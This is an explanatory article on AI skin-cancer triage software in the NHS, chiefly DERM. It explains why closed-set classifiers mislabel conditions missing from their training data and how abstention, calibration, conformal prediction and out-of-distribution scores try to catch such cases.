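# AI skin screening in teledermatology: conditions missing from the training data and the case for out-of-distribution detection

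## Remote skin checks by AI and the conditions missing from training

In teledermatology, dermatologists diagnose skin conditions or decide who needs an appointment remotely, usually from photographs taken earlier at a clinic or at home. In parts of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, software now does some of this work. The main example is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. It takes photographs of a skin lesion, meaning a mole, growth, sore or other abnormal mark, and returns a suspected diagnosis. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that DERM was going live that autumn in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East, a region of about 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it. If DERM labels a lesion benign (harmless), the NHS can discharge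 the patient without a dermatologist seeing the photographs.

AI skin-screening software learns a short list of diagnoses from labelled examples, but patients have hundreds of conditions, a few of them rare cancers. A disease or lesion type without its own class in the training data is an unseen condition, and the software still produces an output when shown one. This failure is separate from the more familiar one of missing a cancer that is on the list. Software can be very good at finding melanoma and still be unable to name a tumour that belongs to none of its training classes.

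### One patient's route

Bradford Teaching Hospitals' leaflet *Dermatology Imaging Clinic* (2026) describes what happens after a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected skin cancer. The patient fills in a short questionnaire and attends an imaging clinic within two weeks. Staff ask about medical history, obtain consent and photograph the lesion with a smartphone, first directly and then through a lit magnifying lens called a dermatoscope (a technique known as dermoscopy). The photography takes about 20 minutes. DERM then analyses the images. Either the hospital discharges the patient to the GP, with a letter or a phone call, or the dermatology team sees the patient face to face the same day and may remove a skin sample. Lesions that staff cannot photograph through the lens go straight to the doctors.

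Other hospitals arrange the last step differently. At Dorset County Hospital, a dermatologist also reviews the images that DERM labels benign. A second read is a clinician's check of a case the software would discharge. Use is autonomous when a benign result leads to discharge without a second read. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they have confidence in their local set-up. Discharged patients are advised to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes, so in autonomous use the next check on a wrong benign result depends on the patient noticing something and going back.

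The volume of referrals is driving the use of AI skin checks. NHS England counted more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and 120,000 of those patients did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the standard 28 days. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In it, NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, conditionally recommends DERM. Most of the work on the urgent pathway consists of telling people that they do not have cancer, and DERM can take over that work.

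### What DERM can answer

DERM processes an image in three steps, according to Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for hospitals. The software first checks that the picture shows skin and is of the expected type, dermoscopic or ordinary. It then checks that the picture is not too dark or blurred. Finally, it analyses the lesion and returns one of twelve labels. The plain-language meanings below follow Skin Analytics' *DERM Patient Information Leaflet* (2026).

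| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Possible melanoma | A cancer that can spread to other organs |
| Possible squamous cell carcinoma (SCC) | A cancer that can spread locally and, rarely, to other organs |
| Probable basal cell carcinoma (BCC) | The commonest skin cancer, usually slow-growing |
| Probable Bowen's disease, or intraepidermal carcinoma | An early, pre-cancerous growth in the top layer of the skin |
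| Probable actinic keratosis | A scaly patch from sun damage, with a small risk of becoming SCC |
| Possible atypical naevus | An odd-looking mole that is not cancer |
| Benign: vascular lesion | A blood vessel mark |
| Benign: seborrhoeic keratosis | A harmless scaly patch |
| Benign: dermatofibroma | A firm bump |
| Benign: solar lentigo | A sun spot |
| Benign: melanocytic naevus | An ordinary mole |
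| Benign | Harmless, with no type given |

The company calls a label "probable" when more than 30% of the lesions that receive it are actually of the type it names, and "possible" when the share is lower.

Each condition has its own threshold, and if a lesion passes several, DERM reports the most serious condition. Melanoma ranks first, followed by SCC, BCC, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. If a brown, scaly lesion passes the thresholds for both seborrhoeic keratosis and melanoma, DERM reports "possible melanoma" and a dermatologist looks at it. The rule is meant to reduce missed cancers, even though it leads to extra referrals.

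DERM can only choose among the labels on its list, and none of them means "none of these". Skin Analytics warns hospitals that DERM does not screen for unlisted lesions, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026), written for a newer version that people may also use as a self-check, warns them that the software may not identify rare skin cancers. The error messages concern only the picture, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma should pass both image checks. If the tumour looks enough like an SCC, the patient still reaches a dermatologist, and the wrong label does little harm. If it looks more like a blood vessel mark, the result may be "benign".

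### Why the probabilities always add up

A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained on pictures of the digits 0 to 5 will label a picture of a 7 as one of those six digits.

In most neural networks of this kind the last step is a formula named softmax. For each class *j* the network computes a raw score *o*<sub>j</sub>, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the *K* raw scores into probabilities:

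p(class *j*) = exp(*o*<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(*o*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*o*<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(*o*<sub>K</sub>)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) states the "closed world" assumption behind this, that every input belongs to one of the *K* classes. No probability is left for an input that belongs to none of them.

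In an invented example, a network with four classes is given images of two lesions. The first is a Merkel cell carcinoma, a condition missing from its training data, and the second is a typical blood vessel mark, of which the training data included thousands.

| Class | Raw score, unseen tumour | Probability | Raw score, typical vessel mark | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign vascular lesion | −1.0 | 91.0% | 3.0 | 91.0% |
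| BCC | −4.0 | 4.5% | 0.0 | 4.5% |
| SCC | −4.5 | 2.7% | −0.5 | 2.7% |
| Melanoma | −5.0 | 1.7% | −1.0 | 1.7% |

For the unseen tumour, the four exponentials are 0.368, 0.018, 0.011 and 0.007, which sum to 0.404. "Vascular lesion" therefore gets a probability of 0.368 divided by 0.404, or 91%. It is the best fit of the four classes, but all four raw scores are low, so the network has found little evidence for any of them. The real vessel mark's raw scores are all 4 points higher, but its probabilities are the same, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. The probabilities therefore don't reflect the overall strength of the evidence, and a doctor who sees only the 91% cannot tell the two patients apart.

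*Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the others, so an unknown sample gets a high score for the nearest class. The paper contrasts this with sigmoid outputs, which give each class its own yes-or-no probability and need not sum to one. A network trained this way can give every class a low probability. This is a real improvement for lesions that resemble no known class, but it helps much less with a rare cancer that closely resembles a common harmless bump.

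A system that refuses any case whose highest probability falls below a cut-off can still miss an unfamiliar condition. In the example, a cut-off of 90% would let the tumour through. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had observed that thresholding uncertainty rejects some unfamiliar inputs, but that nobody had shown that it formally limits the risk from inputs far outside the known classes.

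It is uncertain how closely this arithmetic matches DERM. Skin Analytics describes a separate threshold for each condition, which is not the same as picking the largest softmax probability, and does not give the formula behind the scores in its instructions. The fixed list of labels, however, is documented.

### Three ways for a disease to be new

Merkel cell carcinoma and skin lymphoma are well-described diseases that pathologists know how to identify. They are missing from training sets because they are rare, and a developer may have only a handful of photographs of them. The correct diagnosis for these patients is therefore not on the list of conditions the model can choose from. These cancers don't always look unusual, and even doctors can mistake early skin lymphoma for eczema.

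Melanoma without pigment is a different problem, because melanoma is already one of the software's labels. Most melanomas are brown or black, but this form is pink, red or skin-coloured. If the software labels one "benign", it has missed a melanoma, and the error counts against its measured accuracy on that cancer. Adding more photographs of this form to the training data would help directly.

Mpox shows how a disease can become new to a population. For decades the virus had caused outbreaks mainly in central and west Africa, but in May 2022 it began to spread widely in Europe and the Americas. A classifier trained on earlier clinic photographs from those regions would have had almost no examples of its sores, however carefully the training set was assembled. DERM's instructions exclude rashes and infections, so mpox illustrates the general problem and is not a condition DERM is meant to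 assess. NICE describes DERM's algorithm as fixed, meaning that it does not update itself, so its list of conditions stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version.

A change of camera, clinic or skin tone is a different problem from a disease the software has no label for. The patient has an ordinary mole or basal cell carcinoma (BCC) and the right label is available, but the picture differs from those in the training set. Skin Analytics restricts hospitals to approved phones and lenses because hardware can affect DERM's performance. It also urges caution with the darkest skin, types V and VI on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, because it has tested the software mostly on lighter skin. A developer can address these weaknesses by collecting pictures from the new camera or of the under-represented patients, but more pictures of the listed diseases do not help a patient whose disease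 is not listed.

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model was trained on, whether the difference lies in the photographic conditions or the disease. An OOD detector might reject a photograph of an ordinary mole because of odd lighting but accept a clear photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, therefore separate shifts between datasets from shifts in meaning, where the disease itself is different. They call an unseen skin disease near-OOD if it resembles the known ones, and an image far-OOD if it plainly shows something else. They consider near-OOD cases harder to detect. DERM's first image check handles far-OOD cases, such as a photograph of a sheet of paper.

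### How much is missing

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier built at Google from the records of an American teledermatology practice that served 17 clinical sites. The classifier covered 26 of the most common conditions, which made up roughly 80% of cases, while hundreds of other conditions made up the rest.

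Guha Roy and colleagues later used a subset of the same records to test the detection of withheld diseases. They set the threshold for a common condition at 100 cases, which gave 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones. The counts in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) add up to 11,297 cases of the common conditions and 3,130 of the rare ones. The common conditions averaged about 435 cases each and the rare ones about 16, and some of the rare ones had a single case. Each rare condition adds little to a clinic's workload, but together they made up 22% of the cases.

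Adding the missing classes is difficult. Guha Roy and colleagues note that earlier work tried rebalancing the classes and using methods designed to learn from very few examples, but neither improved performance on the rare conditions by much. Both also require at least some photographs of each disease, so they can't cover diseases that first appear after training.

The figure of one in five does not apply to the NHS urgent cancer pathway, where the share of patients with conditions missing from training is probably smaller. The American patients had rashes, hair loss and pigment problems as well as growths, whereas DERM is meant only for lesions that raise a suspicion of skin cancer. The missing conditions still include benign and pre-cancerous lesions as well as rare cancers. Clinical experts told NICE that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer, while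 a dermatologist would typically identify the others too. A patient with an unlisted but treatable condition may be correctly reassured about cancer but leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis.

### Counting the errors

A small table can define the usual measures of accuracy. In this example, an imaginary program checks 1,000 urgent referrals, 6% of them cancers, as in NICE's figure. It flags 95% of the cancers and clears 70% of the harmless lesions.

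| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the lesion | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| Program labels it benign | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the program flags, is 95% (57 of 60). Specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it clears, is 70% (658 of 940). Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of lesions labelled benign that are harmless, is 99.5% (658 of 661).

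NPV is the figure that matters to a discharged patient, but it is easy to overinterpret because it depends on how common cancer is. With 200 cancers among the 1,000 patients, the same program's NPV falls to 98.2%. In the original group, a program that called every lesion benign would have an NPV of 94% and miss every cancer.

Overall sensitivity can hide failure on an unseen condition just as thoroughly. If one of the 60 cancers is a Merkel cell carcinoma and the program misses only that one, its overall sensitivity is 98.3% even though its sensitivity for Merkel cell carcinoma is zero. Only a breakdown by disease shows the gap, and with one case in a thousand referrals, a study has to be very large to estimate sensitivity for that disease reliably.

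These measures all depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. If two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless lesions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 83%. Skin Analytics reports that in one of its studies, DERM's AUROC for SCC among biopsied lesions was 88.5% with an iPhone 11 and 84.9% with a Samsung phone, so the camera alone had a measurable effect.

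A positive case for a cancer classifier is an image of a cancer, but for an OOD detector it is an image of a condition missing from the training data, whether dangerous or harmless. A program with an excellent AUROC for detecting cancer can still be close to guessing when it has to detect unfamiliar conditions.

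## When theory says a classifier should decline to answer

A program that classifies skin lesions can abstain, which means giving no diagnosis and passing the case to a person. Whether it should abstain on a given lesion depends on how likely cancer is, how much harm a missed cancer would do, and how much of a dermatologist's time a review would take. C. K. Chow studied this kind of choice in 1957 and gave the rule for making it its standard form in 1970.

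### Chow's rule

Suppose the program can discharge a patient, refer them for a face-to-face appointment, or pass the photographs to a dermatologist for review. Let *p* be the probability that the lesion is cancer. Assign a loss of *C*<sub>m</sub> to a missed cancer, *C*<sub>a</sub> to a needless appointment and *C*<sub>r</sub> to a review. For simplicity, assume the reviewer is always right and correct discharges and referrals have zero loss. The expected loss is then *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub> for a discharge, (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>a</sub> for a referral and *C*<sub>r</sub> for a review.

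The best action is the cheapest one. Discharge is cheaper than review when *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub> is less than *C*<sub>r</sub>, so the program should discharge only when

*p* < *C*<sub>r</sub> / *C*<sub>m</sub>

By the same reasoning, the classifier should refer directly when *p* is above 1 − *C*<sub>r</sub>/*C*<sub>a</sub>, and pass cases between the two thresholds to a person. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives the thresholds for any set of costs. If the review cost is too high, the thresholds cross and no cases go to a person.

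In a hypothetical example, a review carries a penalty of 1, an unnecessary appointment 5 and a missed cancer 200. To minimize the expected penalty, the program should discharge patients whose probability of cancer is below 0.5%, refer those above 80% and send the rest for review.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of discharge | Cost of referral | Cost of review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
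| 0.2% | 0.4 | 4.99 | 1 | Discharge |
| 2% | 4 | 4.9 | 1 | Pass to a person |
| 90% | 180 | 0.5 | 1 | Refer |

The lesion with a 2% risk is very probably harmless, but a review is still the best choice because the loss from missing a cancer is so large. If that loss is 50 units, the discharge threshold rises to 2%. At 1,000 units it falls to 0.1%. At 15 units it would be 6.7%. Only 6% of urgent referrals are cancers, so the rule would then allow the NHS to discharge an average urgent referral without looking at the photographs.

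The same arithmetic applies to the second read. The hypothetical program in the earlier table labelled 661 lesions benign, three of them cancers. Checking them all takes 661 reviews and prevents three misses if the dermatologist catches every cancer. If each missed cancer is weighted as equal to 200 reviews, those three misses equal 600 reviews, so autonomous use is slightly better. The second read is the better choice once a missed cancer is weighted at more than about 220 reviews, or about 245 if the dermatologist catches only 90% of the missed cancers.

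The harm from missing a cancer also depends on its type, since melanoma is much more dangerous than BCC. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) asked ten experts how probable a malignancy had to be before they would cut a lesion out, and applied these thresholds to a classifier's output on 1,511 images. Removing every lesion the classifier rated more likely malignant than not would have caught 68.4% of the melanomas, compared with 85.4% using the experts' thresholds.

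Lower thresholds also mean more surgery. Barata and colleagues ran another test on images from 524 high-risk patients, who had 55 early melanomas in total. At the experts' median threshold, doctors following the classifier would have removed 14 of the melanomas, and 13 patients would have lost more than three harmless lesions. At the lowest threshold any expert chose, doctors would have removed 27 melanomas, but 98 patients would have lost more than three harmless ones.

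### Calibration

Chow's rule requires the true probability of cancer, but a network supplies only an estimate. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 2% of the lesions it gives a 2% chance of cancer are cancers. Suppose a program gives a 0.3% chance to a group of lesions of which 1.2% are cancers. With the costs above, following the rule means discharging these patients at an average cost of 2.4 units each, when a review would have cost 1 unit.

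Calibration is different from accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the overall average as its probability. On the urgent pathway, such a classifier would give every patient a 6% chance of cancer, and Chow's rule would send them all for review.

To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and leaves the top diagnosis unchanged. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*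 (2026) used a temperature of about 2.5 and reached a calibration error of 0.91%.

That is a good result, but an average gap of 0.91 percentage points is still almost twice the 0.5% discharge threshold in the example. Before using Chow's rule, a developer would need to check calibration among lesions with a very low predicted risk of cancer. This takes a lot of data, because 1,000 lesions with a true risk of 0.5% would include five cancers on average, and chance alone could easily produce two or eight.

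Temperature scaling does not help a classifier tell a known disease from an unseen one. In the earlier softmax example, dividing the raw scores by 2.5 lowers the probability of "vascular lesion" from 91% to 57% for both the vessel mark and the Merkel cell carcinoma. The developer fits the divisor on known diseases, so the tumour gets the probability that suits known lesions with the same raw scores.

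### Answering only the confident cases

In selective prediction, a classifier answers the cases where its confidence is high and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage at every confidence cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve. The table below shows six points on the curve for an invented classifier and 1,000 lesions, ranked by confidence.

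| Coverage | Lesions answered | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 66 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

Passing the least confident tenth of the lesions (100 cases) to a dermatologist removes 34 of the 100 errors. Later deferrals remove fewer, and three errors remain among the 200 most confident answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, risk would stay at about 10% however many cases the program deferred. Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, the area under the curve divided by its width, which is about 3.9% over the range in the table. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes it this way.

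In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Khan and Ahmad (2026) tested selective prediction on a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic images with eight diagnoses. They trained on 70% of the images and tested on 20%. Their system combines three networks, runs each one 30 times with random parts switched off, and defers the cases with the weakest total evidence.

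| Share deferred | Accuracy on the rest | Melanomas missed | BCCs missed | SCCs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

The miss rates are calculated only over the cancers that the system did not defer. They probably overstate the danger, because a melanoma labelled as SCC counts as missed even though the patient would still see a doctor. Deferring a fifth of the cases roughly halved the misses for all three cancers. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.1% when 10% of cases went to a specialist, and to 98.2% when 20% did.

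Every test image in Khan and Ahmad's study belonged to one of the eight diagnoses in the training data. The results are good evidence that deferral catches difficult cases of known diseases, but they cannot show how well it works on an unseen one. Suppose we add ten tumours of an unseen type to the invented 1,000 lesions, and the program confidently labels them all benign. The most confident group now has 210 lesions and 13 errors, so its risk rises from 1.5% to 6.2%. The most confident 410 lesions have a lower risk, 4.4%, so raising the cut-off to keep only the top 210 would make the remaining answers less reliable.

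### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, describe several versions. The simplest has four steps:

1. Set aside some lesions with known diagnoses that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
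2. Give each of these lesions a score, equal to one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. With *n* calibration lesions, multiply (1 − α) by (*n* + 1), round up, and take the score at that position, counting from the smallest. This score, a quantile, is the threshold.
4. For a new lesion, compute the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

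Suppose nine calibration lesions have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90, and the acceptable error rate is 20%. The threshold is the eighth score (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 0.65, so a diagnosis enters the set if its probability is at least 35%. A new lesion with 50% for SCC, 38% for BCC and 12% for everything else gets the set {SCC, BCC}.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration lesions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new lesion's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor network produces larger sets.

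For diseases in the training data, the size of a classifier's prediction set reflects how hard the case is. In *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023) tested a classifier with seven possible diagnoses, using sets designed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The sets averaged 2.84 diagnoses when the classifier's top choice was right and 5.54 when it was wrong. A clinic could therefore refer patients with large sets to a dermatologist.

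However, the guarantee is only an average over all patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on seven skin conditions with 500 calibration images. Coverage, the share of sets containing the true diagnosis, met the target overall, but was above it for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and the other five conditions. When the researchers grouped the diagnoses into benign and malignant, most sets were too mixed to guide treatment. They also warn against trusting a set because it contains only one diagnosis, since the guarantee does not apply to such sets separately.

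Calibrating each class separately fixes the imbalance if there are enough cases. *OraRefer* (2026) did this with photographs of the mouth, sorting patients into the same three actions as Chow's rule. It referred 29% directly, sent 39% for clinician review and returned 32% to routine care. Of the patients who needed referral, 5.1% were sent to routine care, close to the 5% target. A rare skin cancer often has too few cases for this method. With fewer than nine calibration cases of a disease, the method can guarantee 90% coverage for that disease only by including it in every patient's prediction set.

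### Why the guarantee fails for an unseen disease

A developer cannot adjust the prediction sets for a disease that has no calibration cases. If the developer calibrates only on the listed diseases, a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma is not exchangeable with the calibration patients. The prediction set also contains only listed diagnoses, so it can never include the true one, and coverage for this disease is zero whatever error rate the developer chooses. In the nine-lesion example, the tumour to which the classifier assigned 91% for "vascular lesion" gets a set with that single label, the same as a typical vessel mark.

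How much this lowers overall coverage depends on how common the missing diseases are. In the American teledermatology records that Guha Roy and Ren used, 22% of cases had a rare condition. If a developer calibrates on the common conditions alone and reaches 90% coverage for them, coverage for all patients is 0.78 × 90%, or about 70%. If the missing diseases make up one case in a thousand, overall coverage is 89.9%, so auditors who checked only the average would find almost nothing wrong, even though every patient with a missing disease got a wrong list.

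Collecting calibration cases from consecutive, unfiltered patients helps, but a later patient may still be the first with some disease. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the probability that the next case has a new label. In one of their examples, that probability is one half, so coverage cannot exceed 50% despite a 90% target.

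Xie and colleagues propose adding a "joker" to the set, a label for any disease not yet observed. They decide when to include it using an old method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If 12 conditions appear exactly once among 1,000 patients, the chance that the next patient has a new condition is about 1.2%. Adding the joker this way restores the average guarantee, but in its simplest form the estimate uses only past diagnoses and is the same for every patient. Identifying the patient with the new disease requires information from the image, such as an OOD score that is higher for images less like the training data.

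### Doubt between known diseases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain: the case could belong to more than one known class (ambiguity rejection), or it is unlike the training data (novelty rejection). The methods above are designed for ambiguity, and Hagos and colleagues found that they handle it much better than novelty. They compared prediction sets for cervical smears with the labels of four experts, and in the best case the size of the set reflected the experts' disagreement with a score of 92.9%. When they gave the same three networks images of bone marrow, an entirely different tissue, the sets became larger for only one of them.

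Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for abstaining when some images are ambiguous among the known classes and others come from outside them. The classifier abstains when the sum of two terms is too high. The first is the doubt among known classes, which is the only term that Chow's rule or a confidence cut-off uses. The second is how likely the image is to come from outside the known classes relative to within them.

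The missing term can reverse the decision. Suppose that, given a photograph, the true probabilities are 79.8% for a blood vessel mark, 0.2% for the listed cancers and 20% for an unseen cancer. A perfectly trained closed-set classifier leaves out the unseen cancer and divides the other two probabilities by 0.8. This gives 99.75% for the vessel mark and 0.25% for cancer, which is below the 0.5% discharge threshold. The real chance of cancer is 20.2%, so discharge has an expected loss of about 40 units, compared with 1 for a review.

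A classifier's confidence can be higher for the patient who needs the doctor more. Suppose one lesion is 60% likely to be a vessel mark and 40% likely to be a dermatofibroma, both harmless and in the training data. Another is 60% likely to be a vessel mark and 40% likely to be a cancer missing from the training data. The ideal classifier gives the first a confidence of 60% and the second 100%, because a vessel mark is the only condition it knows that the second could be. With a cut-off of 80%, a dermatologist would review the harmless lesion but not the possible cancer. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that no fixed cut-off avoids this kind of error in general.

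Real networks only approximate these probabilities, and their confidence falls on some unfamiliar images. If a rare tumour looks partly like an SCC and partly like a dermatofibroma, the network may split the probability between the two, and a low-confidence rule will then pass the case to a person. The rule protects patients with diseases missing from the training data only when confidence happens to fall.

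## How software scores an image as unfamiliar, and what theory says it cannot guarantee

The abstention rule of Narasimhan and colleagues depends partly on the probability that a photograph comes from outside the known classes. An OOD score is a practical substitute for that probability. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software passes the case to a person.

Most OOD scores work with a trained classifier and need no retraining. Some use the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Others use the features, a list of numbers that the network computes just before the raw scores. Guha Roy and colleagues' dermatology classifier computes 512 features for each case.

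### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest OOD score is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

*s* = 1 − max<sub>j</sub> p(class *j*)

The score relies on the classifier being unsure about a disease missing from its training data. It fails when the new disease resembles one known class much more than the others. In the earlier four-class example, the classifier assigned "vascular lesion" a probability of 91% for both the Merkel cell carcinoma and the typical vessel mark, so both images score 0.09.

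The energy score uses the quantity that softmax divides out, the sum of the exponentials:

*s* = −log[exp(*o*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*o*<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(*o*<sub>K</sub>)]

The exponentials sum to 0.404 for the tumour, which gives an energy of 0.91, and to 22.06 for the vessel mark, which gives −3.09. The two patients therefore have different energies even though their softmax scores are identical.

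It does so only because the tumour's raw scores were low in that example. Standard training rewards a network for correct probabilities, and adding a constant to all the raw scores for an image leaves those probabilities unchanged. Training therefore may or may not produce low raw scores for unfamiliar images as a by-product. A tumour red and rounded enough to produce the same raw scores as a vessel mark also has the same energy.

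### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread:

*s* = min<sub>c</sub> (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *z* is the image's list of features, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average for class *c*, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared distance from the class average divided by the variance.

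The nearest-neighbour score uses individual training images instead of class centres. It is the distance from *z* to the features of the closest training image. Using the *k*-th closest image instead reduces the influence of a single odd photograph.

These two scores can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose seborrhoeic keratoses come in pale and dark forms, and a network has one feature, which measures darkness. Six training images of these keratoses have values −3.2, −3.0, −2.8, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, so the class average is 0 and the variance is 9.03. A tumour of an unseen type has the value 0, and a new dark keratosis has the value 3.1.

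| Score | Unseen tumour (0) | Known keratosis (3.1) | Image ranked as less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1.06 | The keratosis |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 2.8 | 0.1 | The tumour |

The tumour gets a perfect Mahalanobis score as a keratosis, although no keratosis in the training data looks like it. The formula treats each class as a single cluster around its average, and in this example the tumour falls at the average, where there are no training images. Xuan Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* that this is a real weakness in dermatology because lesions with the same diagnosis vary so much.

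The nearest-neighbour score can make ordinary cases of a known disease look unfamiliar when the disease has few training photographs, because those photographs are widely spaced.

Xuan Li's team proposed using an isolation forest on the features instead. Each tree in the forest picks a feature at random and cuts the training images into two groups at a random value. It then cuts each group again, and so on. An image with extreme values usually ends up alone after a few cuts, so a short path through the tree suggests that it is unusual. If *P* is the image's average path length over all the trees and *P*<sub>avg</sub> is the average for training images, the score is

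*s* = 2<sup>−*P*/*P*<sub>avg</sub></sup>

An image with a typical path scores 0.5, and one with half the typical path length scores 0.71. The team built a forest of 200 trees for each diagnosis and took each image's score from the forest in which it looked most normal. The method does not assume that a class forms a single cloud, but it relies on new diseases having extreme values. It would miss the tumour in the keratosis example, because the tumour's value of 0 is not extreme and in every tree the tumour follows the same path as one of the known keratoses at −2.8 and 2.8.

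### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns how common each kind of image is in the training data. It assigns a new image *x* a probability density p(*x*), and the OOD score is −log p(*x*). Zhang and Wischik report in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this approach fails in practice with deep networks, although it seems the most direct one because it needs no diagnoses and scores the image itself.

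One reason is that a rare image may still be of a known kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bell curves. Known images have values centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones have values centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known images gives low density to values far from 0 in either direction. It therefore flags known images at −2 as readily as unfamiliar ones at 2, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks images by their value and reaches 92.1%, the best possible.

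Zhang and Wischik defend a likelihood ratio, which divides an image's density under a model of unfamiliar images by its density under a model of known ones. With the two correct bell curves, the ratio also reaches 92.1%. However, choosing the curve for unfamiliar images requires deciding in advance what they look like.

### Training with known outliers

Developers often have some photographs outside the main classes, such as a few cases each of several rare diseases. In outlier exposure, they use these during training to teach the network to be unsure. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes the usual choice as a large and varied set of outliers that stands in for the unfamiliar inputs to come. The training loss has two parts:

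loss = (error on known images) + α × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

With four classes, the second part is smallest when the network gives an outlier a 25% probability of belonging to each class. The weight α sets how much this matters relative to diagnosing known diseases correctly. After training, the developer uses the maximum softmax probability as before and hopes that new diseases also get low values.

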